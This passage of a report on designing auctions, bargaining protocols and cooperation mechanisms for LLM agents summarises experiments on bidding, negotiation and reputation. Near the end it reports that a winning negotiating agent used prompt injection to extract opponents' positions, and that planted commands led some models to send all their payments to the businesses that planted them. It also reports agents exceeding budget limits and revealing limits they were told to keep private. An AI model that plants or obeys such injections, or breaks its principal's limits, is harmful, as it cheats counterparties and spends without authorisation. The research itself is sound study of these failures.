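Errors of $10 to $20 also largely disappeared in the clock auction. However, a clock auction ends before the winner shows how high it would have gone, so it can hide the fact that the winner would have overpaid. It also needs many more model calls, since an agent that leaves at $25 has already made about 50 decisions.

Adding text to the sealed auction takes fewer resources. Zhu and colleagues tried twenty additions or rewordings, five of which appear below. Each figure is the average distance between bid and value across the four models, counting both overbids and underbids as errors.

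| Text added to the prompt | Without ($) | With ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what happens on winning and on losing | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| State that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Predict what the other bidders will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Adopt a risk-averse attitude | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The first two texts give the agent a useful fact about the rule, while the other three only tell it what to think about or what attitude to take. Matching gave a similar result. Telling agents that a rejection only redirects their application cut the share of school pairs they ranked in the wrong order from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent, while asking them to plan for one rejection raised it to 7.8 per cent. The average gains in the auction are uncertain because they narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after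 correction for all twenty tests.

Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made mistakes. Four newer ones, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, bid within an average of 3 cents of their values under the standard wording, so the helpful texts could barely improve their bids.

### Understanding or recognition

An agent that bids truthfully may have worked out from the rules that truthful bidding is safe, or it may have recognised an auction that is common in economics textbooks. Rewording the rules helps to separate these explanations. Zhu and colleagues reworded the standard payment rule to say that the winner pays a "price to win", equal to the highest rival bid. This described the same auction without using the words "second-highest bid".

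GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini continued to bid truthfully. Claude Sonnet 5, which had bid exactly its value under the standard wording, was now off by an average of $8.70. In many of its written plans, it derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, where each of n bidders offers (n − 1)/n of its value. With three bidders, this means bidding a third below value, or about $8 below an average value, which accounts for most of the error. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error also rose, from $0.12 to $2.24.

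This is good evidence that Sonnet 5 relied on recognising the textbook case and picked the wrong one when the wording changed. GPT-5's results fit either explanation, since it may recognise the auction under more descriptions. An older model, GPT-4o, seems to have approached every auction the same way. It planned to bid below its value in 66 per cent of first-price auctions and 68 per cent of second-price ones, although this is sensible only in first-price auctions.

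The matching results are also ambiguous. Hoshino and colleagues found that agents named mechanisms and mentioned their dominant strategies without prompting, which suggests that they recognised the mechanisms. Recognition could equally explain why the agents lied under the Boston mechanism, since its weaknesses are just as well known.

An agent's own explanation does little to show whether it understands an auction or only recognizes it. When Zhu and colleagues told agents that their bid determined only whether they won, the agents bid better, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point. Recognizing the auction correctly may be enough when both the auction and its wording are standard. A custom rule has no textbook answer to recall, so designers should test it with the exact prompt that agents will receive and with several rewordings. They should also test a version in which truthful bidding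 is no longer best. If the bids don't change, the agents probably bid truthfully under the original rule out of habit.

### Conditions for practical use

These experiments gave each agent its exact value or ranking. A deployed agent usually has to estimate how much an extra GPU would help, and no payment rule can correct a bad estimate.

Payments discourage exaggeration only if the agent values what it gives up. If an agent gets 100 credits for a job and unspent credits expire when the job ends, it has no reason to save them and may bid them all on the first useful item. Designers can let unspent credits carry over or convert spending into a real charge to the principal. With a strict budget, however, a sequence of auctions may not be strategyproof even if each auction is strategyproof on its own. Suppose an agent has 10 credits and expects two auctions, with items worth 9 and 10 credits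 to it. If it bids truthfully in the first auction and pays 8, it can't afford a price of 5 in the second, where it would have gained more.

Each principal also has to bid under a single identity. In the two-GPU example without C, A bids 12 for the pair and B values one GPU at 7, so B loses if it bids honestly. Now B registers a second agent, and each of its two agents bids 13 for one GPU. Their total of 26 beats A's 12. To calculate the first agent's payment, the allocator removes that agent and finds that the best remaining allocation is worth 13, which the second agent already gets. The first agent therefore pays 0, and so does the second. B gets both GPUs for free, as two separate bidders could by coordinating false bids. Limiting the number of agents prevents this only if the system also ties every agent to a verified principal and combines that principal's bids.

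VCG also requires the allocator to find the best allocation exactly. There are nearly 10 million ways to give ten different items to five agents, and about 95 trillion for twenty items. Good software avoids checking them all, but some cases still take too long. To calculate the payments, the allocator also has to solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out. A fast approximation can make lying profitable, because the argument for honesty depends on the allocator finding the true maximum. The problem is much easier when the items are identical and each agent wants only one. With k items, the k highest bidders win and each pays the highest losing bid.

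Requests that arrive over time need a different rule, because the allocator must accept or reject each one before it sees the next. When each agent wants one complete job, a general solution is to use a monotone acceptance rule and charge each accepted agent a critical payment. Under a monotone rule, reporting a higher value never turns acceptance into rejection, and reporting a longer or larger job never turns rejection into acceptance. The critical payment is the lowest value at which the rule would have accepted the same request.

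Suppose the rule currently accepts a two-hour job at any reported value of 6 credits or more. An agent whose job is worth 9 pays 6, whether it reports 9 or 20. An agent whose job is worth only 5 can get it accepted by reporting 6, but it then pays 6 and loses 1 credit. Claiming that the job takes one hour might lower the threshold to 4, but the job would stop half finished and the agent would have paid for nothing.

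Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, trained a neural network to make these decisions and designed it to satisfy the monotone condition however it was trained. In a test with four types of resource, the network achieved 97.8 per cent of an upper bound calculated with all requests known in advance, compared with 93.8 per cent for a simpler learned rule and 89.0 per cent for first-come, first-served, which ignores reported values. Some systems may therefore need nothing more elaborate than first-come, first-served. The test favoured the network, because Dehghan and colleagues chose interactions between resources that the simpler rule could not represent.

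The proof assumes that the allocator knows when each request really arises. This holds for a job that has to start as soon as its owner submits it. But an agent with a flexible deadline could wait until the servers are less busy and the threshold has dropped. An owner with several jobs could also hold one back to make another cheaper.

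## Bargaining protocols

Two agents that trade directly, without an auctioneer or an agreed auction rule, usually have to find the terms themselves. A bargaining protocol specifies who makes the offers, what an offer may contain, how many rounds there are, what each side has to disclose, and what happens if the two don't agree.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) uses a typical protocol to test agents that haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. The buyer makes the first offer, and the two sides then take turns writing free-form messages for up to 30 rounds. Both know the retail price, but only the seller knows the wholesale cost and only the buyer knows its budget. If they don't agree, there is no sale.

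### Dividing a known gain

Suppose two agents can share 100 units of computing time if they agree on a division. Without an agreement, agent 1 gets 20 units elsewhere and agent 2 gets 40. These are their outside options. In 1950, John Nash proposed that the agents should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over the outside options:

(u_1 − 20) × (u_2 − 40).

If utilities are linear, meaning that every extra unit is worth the same to an agent, u_1 and u_2 are the units each agent receives. They add up to 100, so the two gains add up to 40. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each agent gains 20, and the agents receive 40 and 60 units.

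Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The division should waste nothing, treat agents in identical positions identically, and not depend on the scale either agent uses to measure utility. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen should also leave the division unchanged.

Software could apply the formula directly if it knew the outside options, but an agent can gain by exaggerating its own. If agent 1 claimed an outside option of 30 instead of 20, the gain left to split would be only 30 units, and agent 1 would get 45 instead of 40. If both agents exaggerate enough, their claims add up to more than 100 and the software finds no deal.

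Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 shows how offers and counteroffers can lead to a similar result. The agents take turns to propose a division of one unit, with no limit on the number of rounds, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor d between 0 and 1. Let x be the share that a proposer gets. An agent that rejects an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. The current proposer therefore has to offer dx and keeps 1 − dx. The same reasoning applies in every round, so x = 1 − dx, which gives

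x = 1 / (1 + d).

The first proposer gets 53 per cent if the resource loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay (d = 0.9), and 67 per cent if it loses half (d = 0.5). As the loss from delay shrinks, the shares approach an even split, which is also the Nash bargaining solution when neither agent has an outside option. The agents settle in the first round because both can work out what they would get by waiting.

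A fixed last round changes the prediction because whoever proposes last can demand everything. The table gives the first proposer's share when d = 0.9.

| Rounds allowed | First proposer's share (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 91 |
| 4 | 18 |
| No limit | 53 |

In practice, people often reject very unequal offers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) cites studies in which language models do so too, unless their instructions tell them to act as pure maximisers. A designer can still avoid favouring one side by having software end the talks with a fixed probability after each failed round. If that probability is 10 per cent and a breakdown leaves both agents with nothing, the risk of breakdown replaces the discount factor and the first proposer again gets 53 per cent.

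### Private values and lost trades

Nash and Rubinstein both assume that each agent knows what a deal is worth to the other. Suppose instead that a seller's cost and a buyer's value for one GPU-hour are private, and that each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 credit. In a split-the-difference double auction, both agents name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

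Each agent has a reason to shade its price. A lower bid saves the buyer money on every trade that still happens, and costs it only the trades that were barely worth making. This game has an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c name the prices

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 0.42, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would gain at a price of 0.45. A pair trades only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 9 in 32 trade. The missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains, so the auction still captures 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 per cent. The average gain is 9/64 credits per pair, out of a possible 1/6.

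Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no protocol can avoid such losses entirely. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible item, both risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average profit. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range. The ranges overlap, so it isn't certain in advance whether a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no protocol has an equilibrium that completes every worthwhile trade, leaves each agent at least as well off on average as staying out, and runs without outside money. In the example with uniform values and costs, such a protocol can achieve at most 27/32 of the possible average gains from trade.

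Better reasoning alone cannot remove this loss, because the agents in the example already reason perfectly. Two more capable models would calculate the same bids. A designer has to change one of the conditions instead:

- A platform could pay a subsidy. It would charge the buyer the seller's reported cost and pay the seller the buyer's reported value. Honest reports are then safe, because neither agent's report affects its own price, but the platform loses the entire gain from every trade.
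- An auditor could verify the seller's cost, so that it is no longer private.
- Many buyers and sellers could trade in one market, where a single agent's bid rarely changes the price.

A fixed price of 0.5 that each side can only accept or reject is much simpler. It is strategyproof and needs no subsidy, but it captures only 75 per cent of the gains.

The theorem also affects how to judge a negotiating agent, since an agent that bargains well may still miss a trade. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies bargaining over supply contracts and uses an equilibrium with private information as its benchmark. This helps distinguish an agent that walks away for good reason from one that destroys value by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than none.

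### What reasoning and instructions can improve

LLM agents also miss gains that the theorem does not rule out, and reasoning can recover some of these. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had two copies of a model divide items such as books, hats and balls that they valued differently. The copies could exchange messages for up to five turns before submitting secret proposals, and both scored zero if the proposals conflicted. In English, GPT-5 scored 32 out of 100 without reasoning and 88 with it, while Claude 4 scored 90 without and 94 with. The score also reflects how often a model followed the required format, so GPT-5's gain may not come entirely from better bargaining. Across three games, reasoning raised GPT-5's costs by nearly 400 per cent.

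The instructions an agent receives can also matter. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents, which all ran on the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, negotiated about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, a lease or a job offer, and could walk away from any negotiation. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth and dominance.

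Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, where several terms were open. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. Selection may explain part of this difference, because warm agents may reach deals with tough opponents that other agents would have walked away from, and such deals probably earn fewer points.

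The prompt with the best combined results required its agent to prepare before negotiating by setting its priorities, an acceptable price range and a walk-away point, and by considering what the other side might want. The agent reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93 per cent of its competitors. One successful prompt can't prove that preparation caused these results, but they are consistent with Hakimov and colleagues' findings on reasoning.

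Instructions seemed to matter less when agents traded real goods. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents posted listings and haggled in free text, without a fixed protocol, and could not consult their owners. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals were honored, where every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Participants rated the deals as fair on average. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether its items sold. It also had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who gave such instructions.

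The two results don't necessarily conflict. Competition entrants wrote whole strategies for a small model, while many employees asked only for a tone or a tactic in a short interview. With only 69 participants, Anthropic could also have missed a moderate effect.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents exchanged books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat with its owner, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with the owner's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to the agents having too little information about their owners, rather than to how they traded. The same problem had appeared in the earlier market, where an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. A bargaining protocol cannot supply the missing information, so a designer may gain more from interviewing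 owners for longer than from adding rounds of offers.

### Price limits outside the model

A principal usually wants to set the highest price its agent may pay or the lowest it may accept. Zhu, Sun and colleagues wrote these limits into the prompts and instructed the agents to reject any deal that broke them. They tested nine models as buyers and sellers, with budgets from 20 per cent below the wholesale cost to 20 per cent above the retail price. The table shows how often six of the models broke their limits.

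| Model | Bought above budget (%) | Sold below cost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 | 0.50 |
| o3 | 2.73 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 2.98 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76 | 7.91 |

These averages understate the risk in difficult negotiations, because no buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price. When the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost, Qwen2.5-7B sold at a loss almost 18.5 per cent of the time. The best bargainer overall, o3, still overspent more often than GPT-4o-mini.

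Real customers can exploit this weakness. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded a Claude model that ran an office shop into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A program that checked every price before completing a sale would have blocked those sales whatever the customers wrote, but only if the agent had no other way to pay or deliver.

It is better to cap the price a buyer agent can pay at its principal's outside option, or at the budget if that is lower, than at the budget alone. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulation, the outside option was to buy the same product elsewhere at the retail price, yet several models paid more than that when they had a large budget. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, although its prompt told it not to do so unless necessary. A cap equal to the budget would have allowed these purchases.

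Buyers with larger budgets also obtained smaller discounts, and the gap between the largest and smallest budgets was nearly 9 percentage points. Some of this gap is automatic, since a buyer with a budget below the retail price must get a discount to stay within it. But the models also tended to accept the first price that fell within a generous budget. A designer can therefore give the agent only a lower target and leave the true limit out of the prompt, which also prevents the agent from disclosing it. But the agent may then spend several rounds on a deal that the software will refuse, and the other side can learn something about the limit from each refusal.

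Software can also choose the offers. Hakimov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xia and colleagues in which a deterministic program set the prices and a language model wrote the messages, with substantial improvements in completed deals and profit margins.

### Offers in a fixed format

Checking a price requires knowing exactly what the agents have agreed, which is often unclear in free text. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to read each conversation and decide whether the buyer had accepted. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Agents can discuss anything in text messages, but a business makes an offer by sending a form that lists items, quantities and prices. To accept, the customer's agent sends a payment that includes the form's identifier.

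Albayaydh and Zhao tested how much a fixed negotiation format helps. They designed the format for A2A, Google's standard for delegating tasks between agents, and MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. Neither standard defines what counts as a valid offer. In the test, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. Agent 1 valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and agent 2 had the opposite values. Total value is highest, at 400, when agent 1 gets all of A and agent 2 gets all of B. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but yields only 300.

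In the free-text condition, the agents were prompted to find a division acceptable to both. In the other two conditions, they had to use a fixed format for offers, and in one, a program also checked each message before delivering it. The table gives the average total value of completed deals as a percentage of the optimum, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Free text | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
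|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 (10.2) | 75.8 (15.2) | 78.2 (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1 (9.3) | 83.5 (6.6) | 82.8 (5.8) |

The format clearly improved Llama 4 Scout's deals but not those of the smaller model, Llama 3.1. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasise that checking made both models' results more consistent. With 30 trials per condition, the evidence for this is convincing for Llama 3.1, but Llama 4 Scout's change from 6.6 to 5.8 could easily be due to chance. Both models are small by current standards, so stronger ones may need less help.

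The best argument for a fixed format is that software can misread free text. Llama 3.1 appeared to fail in three of 30 free-text negotiations, but when Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts, they found that their software had missed agreements in two of the three. In the third, an agent wrote "ACCEPT" beneath its own new proposal. A payment system that reads free text could make the same mistakes.

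Free text also gives the other side a way to attack. The agent that claimed the most value in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message so that the receiving model follows them, to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. In Bansal and colleagues' market, businesses put similar commands in their descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent these businesses all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. A fixed format for offers does not stop these attacks if the model also reads the text. Removing the text would take away information that customers' agents used, such as whether a business had parking or outdoor seating.

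### Packages over several issues

In the two-good example, agents that settle A first and then B will probably split each evenly, because neither has a reason to give up more of A before it knows how much of B it will get. A package offer covers all the issues at once, so an agent can give up one good in return for the other. But allowing packages is not enough to make agents find the best one. The fixed format in Albayaydh and Zhao's test required a proposal for every issue, and the average deal still fell at least 16 per cent short of the optimum.

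An agent can search more effectively by offering two packages that it values equally. Suppose agent 1 offers to take either 60 units of A and 40 of B, or 80 units of A and none of B. Both are worth 160 to agent 1. What remains is worth 160 to agent 2 in the first case and 220 in the second, so agent 2 picks the second, and the total value rises from 320 to 380. Agent 1 doesn't have to state its values, although its offers reveal how it trades one good against the other. None of these experiments tested this method with LLM agents, but software that knows its principal's values could easily generate such pairs.

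### Deadlines and competing offers

Agents sometimes keep negotiating when no deal is possible. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' simulation, weaker buyers with low budgets, especially those running on Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for discounts after the seller had stated a firm minimum, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. A shorter limit would have prevented most of those messages but would also cut off some productive talks. A designer could instead end a negotiation when neither side has improved its offer for, say, three rounds, which is easy to detect if offers follow a fixed format.

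When several sellers compete, the timing of offers can matter more than their content. Bansal and colleagues instructed the customers' agents in their market to find a business that met all requirements at the lowest price, but in tests with three competing offers, the agents chose the first one they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast responses, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the market for contractors, where the model chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

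Accepting the first offer does the customer no harm if all the offers are identical. That may have been the case here, since a related test of whether agents favoured businesses at the top of a list used three identical businesses. But the habit can harm customers when offers differ, and another experiment suggests that agents choose badly among many options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses and then accept their early offers.

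Software can remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together. There is indirect evidence that this would help, since GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position in a list of search results. But Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the third business listed 57 to 67 per cent of the time, so the software should also shuffle the offers. If all requirements and prices are in a fixed format, the software can discard unsuitable offers and pick the cheapest of the rest without calling a model.

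Collecting offers this way turns the negotiation into an auction among the sellers. If the customer pays the cheapest seller the second-lowest price, as in a second-price auction, sellers lose nothing by offering their true minimum price. The customer also has to wait for the deadline, which may not be worthwhile for a $10 lunch.

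## Repeated dealings, reputations and mediators

The bargaining protocols above treat each deal as if it were the only one. If two agents expect to meet again, cooperating can be in each agent's own interest, because the other can respond later to what it does now. Agents that rarely meet twice can get a similar effect from public records of past behavior, and agents that won't meet again can get it from a mediator, a third party that acts for them.

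### The chance of another round

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Suppose that after each round, another follows with probability δ, and that both agents follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever.

An agent that keeps cooperating can expect a total of

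2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

An agent that defects now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. An agent that defects gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it has no net gain if the agents expect at least one more round on average. At δ = 0.8, they expect four more. The threat is credible because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

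If agents know which round is last, the threat of retaliation no longer deters them from defecting. Both defect in the last round because there is no later round in which to retaliate. Since they will defect then anyway, they also have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A designer should therefore avoid telling agents when their dealings will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma whose length the models did not know.

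Under grim trigger, a single mistake also ends cooperation for good. If each agent's action goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because a message gets lost, the chance that neither errs in 50 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. A shorter punishment is safer. With δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection reduce a defector's payoff by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, more than the 1 it gained. A single round reduces it by only 0.8 and would not deter defection.

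### Records for agents that change partners

In a large market, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, but the defector's later partners can punish it if they know what happened. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game in which an agent can give up c to provide another agent with a larger benefit b, and no pair meets twice. If agents value a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, public records can sustain cooperation when γ ≥ c/b. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2, so c/b is again 1/2. If only the two participants see what happened, selfish agents in this game always defect.

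Agents must also be able to tell punishers from defectors. Suppose A defects against B, who has done nothing wrong, and C then defects against A as a punishment. When D meets C, the record shows that C defected in its last round. If D punishes every defection, it defects against C, then D's next partner defects against D, and cooperation breaks down. But if C expects to be punished and so cooperates with A, A's defection goes unpunished.

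The Standing norm, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, avoids both problems. Every agent starts with the label "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting against a good partner. C keeps its good label because A was bad. To apply the norm, D has to know whom C defected against and whether that agent deserved it, which may depend on earlier rounds.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

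A mediator lets agents cooperate even when they won't meet again and have no record of each other's past behavior. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) defines a mediator that acts only for agents that delegate to it, and each agent can choose to act alone instead. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but will defect for the delegating agent if only one does. The table gives agent A's payoffs.

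| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating earns A more than cooperating in every column. It earns 1 more than defecting if B delegates, and the same otherwise. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better. A doesn't need to trust B, but both have to trust the mediator to follow its rule.

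The mediator deters defection by defecting on behalf of a lone delegator. If it cooperated in that case too, B could defect against an agent that had delegated and get 3, so delegating would be no better than cooperating. An example prompt in the appendix to Tewolde and colleagues' paper contains a mediator with this flaw.

In some games, a mediator that sees only how many agents delegated cannot make delegation weakly dominant. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. The best reply to 5 is 4, and the best reply to 4 is 3. The mediator has to name one fixed price for a lone delegator, and no single price is the best reply to both 5 and 4. Universal delegation can still be an equilibrium, because the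 mediator can name 5 when both sellers delegate and 2 when only one does.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a more general result by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz. In any symmetric game, where all players are in the same position, some mediator makes it an equilibrium for every player to delegate, with a total payoff at least as high as in any other equilibrium where everyone delegates.

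### The mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues compared these mechanisms on CoopEval, using the prisoner's dilemma, the traveller's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. The public goods game has three players and a fund that grows by half, so a contributor gets back only half of what it gives. In the trust game, an investor has already entrusted $1 to a partner who quadruples the money, and then decides whether to add $4. The partner chooses whether to share or keep the proceeds without seeing the investor's decision.

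The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own total points, and labelled actions with names such as "A0" that wouldn't reveal their meaning. Agents gave a probability for each action, and software sampled one. Every combination of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed at random each round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

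Under repetition and reputation, the prompt stated an 80 per cent chance of another round and showed the last three rounds. In the simpler form of reputation, agents saw what their partner had done and to whom. In the extended form, they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners. For mediation, each agent proposed a rule, all agents voted on the proposals, and the rule with the most approvals took effect. Agents chose contracts, which attach payments to actions, by the same vote, and every player then had to sign.

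In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report for each game, converted to this scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
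| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much, about half the time in every game except the public goods game. Repetition beat both forms of reputation in all four games, so that result is fairly reliable. The ranking of the top mechanisms is less certain, because contracts did best on average but repetition did best in the trust game. Three runs per match-up are too few to conclude much about any single pairing of models.

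Mediation fell short mainly because agents didn't delegate, and less because the rules were bad. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made universal delegation an equilibrium, and the agents needed to elect only one good proposal. But GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24 and Qwen3-30B 0.58, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. In some cases GPT-4o recognised that delegating was dominant but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

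### Possible cooperation and actual cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation and contracts make cooperation possible among selfish agents, as do repetition and extended reputation if another round is likely enough. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism can produce that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy at any point in the game, even after someone has deviated, which rules out empty threats. The proof uses a strategy like grim trigger, in which agents aim for the better outcome and fall back on the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

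Universal defection can still be an equilibrium under the theorem. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if an agent's partner always defects, the agent gets 0 per round by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it should defect too. Under the mediator above, an agent facing a defector gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Agents therefore still have to settle on the good equilibrium, and the theorem can't be used to predict how often they will. This helps explain how four mechanisms with much the same guarantee could score from 0.23 to 0.80.

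The last column of the table shows what happened when successful models became more common. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more than the others, for 1,000 steps. Without a mechanism, this displaced the more cooperative models, and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. Under these mechanisms, models that failed to cooperate when it was in their interest became less common, so the remaining agents met cooperative partners more often. The column has no figures for reputation because agents change partners under that mechanism, which made this calculation impossible.

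This is encouraging for markets in which principals switch to whichever agent earns most. However, the calculation only reweights payoffs the six models had already earned, and none of the models learned during it. A new model that is better at exploiting others could change the result. Principals also choose agents for other reasons, such as price, so weak models may stay in use for a long time.

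### Why reputation did badly

Under reputation, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode or undercut its partners in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, when no agent had a record yet. Their next partners could see those defections, and agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so agents had little reason to build a good record.

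The extended form may not have given the agents enough extra information to help. The theorem relies on the Standing norm, which needs an unlimited history, but the agents saw only three rounds. For limited histories, Tewolde and colleagues prove only a weaker result, in which threats need not be credible. The agents also had to read a nested record of their partners' partners, and they could not always work out who was in good standing. However, nearly two thirds of the gap between the two forms came from the trust game, so it is unclear how far the harm extends to other games.

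Incentives can't explain some of the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the chance of another round from 70 to 90 per cent should have favoured cooperation, but the score under simple reputation fell from 0.54 to 0.32. Agents could use the reputation records when they had no temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, where joint cooperation is already an equilibrium, the average rose from 3.67 points without a mechanism to 4.96 with simple reputation and 4.89 with extended reputation.

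Zhu, Lin and colleagues had much more success with reputation. Each agent aimed to maximise its own long-term payoff. After each donation decision, the recipient broadcast a free-text judgement of the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without these messages, six of the eight models never donated, and the most generous, GPT-4o mini, donated 36 per cent of the time. With the messages, cooperation ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini rose from 0 to 98 per cent.

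The two experiments differ in several ways, so the messages may not account for the whole contrast. Zhu, Lin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the future far more weight than an 80 per cent chance of another round. They also report results for one model at a time, while the CoopEval populations mixed strong and weak models. But the form of the record clearly mattered. When Zhu, Lin and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention for what the digits meant, and even with the convention, several models did worse than with messages. An agent that writes its judgement in words can also explain that a defection was a deserved punishment.

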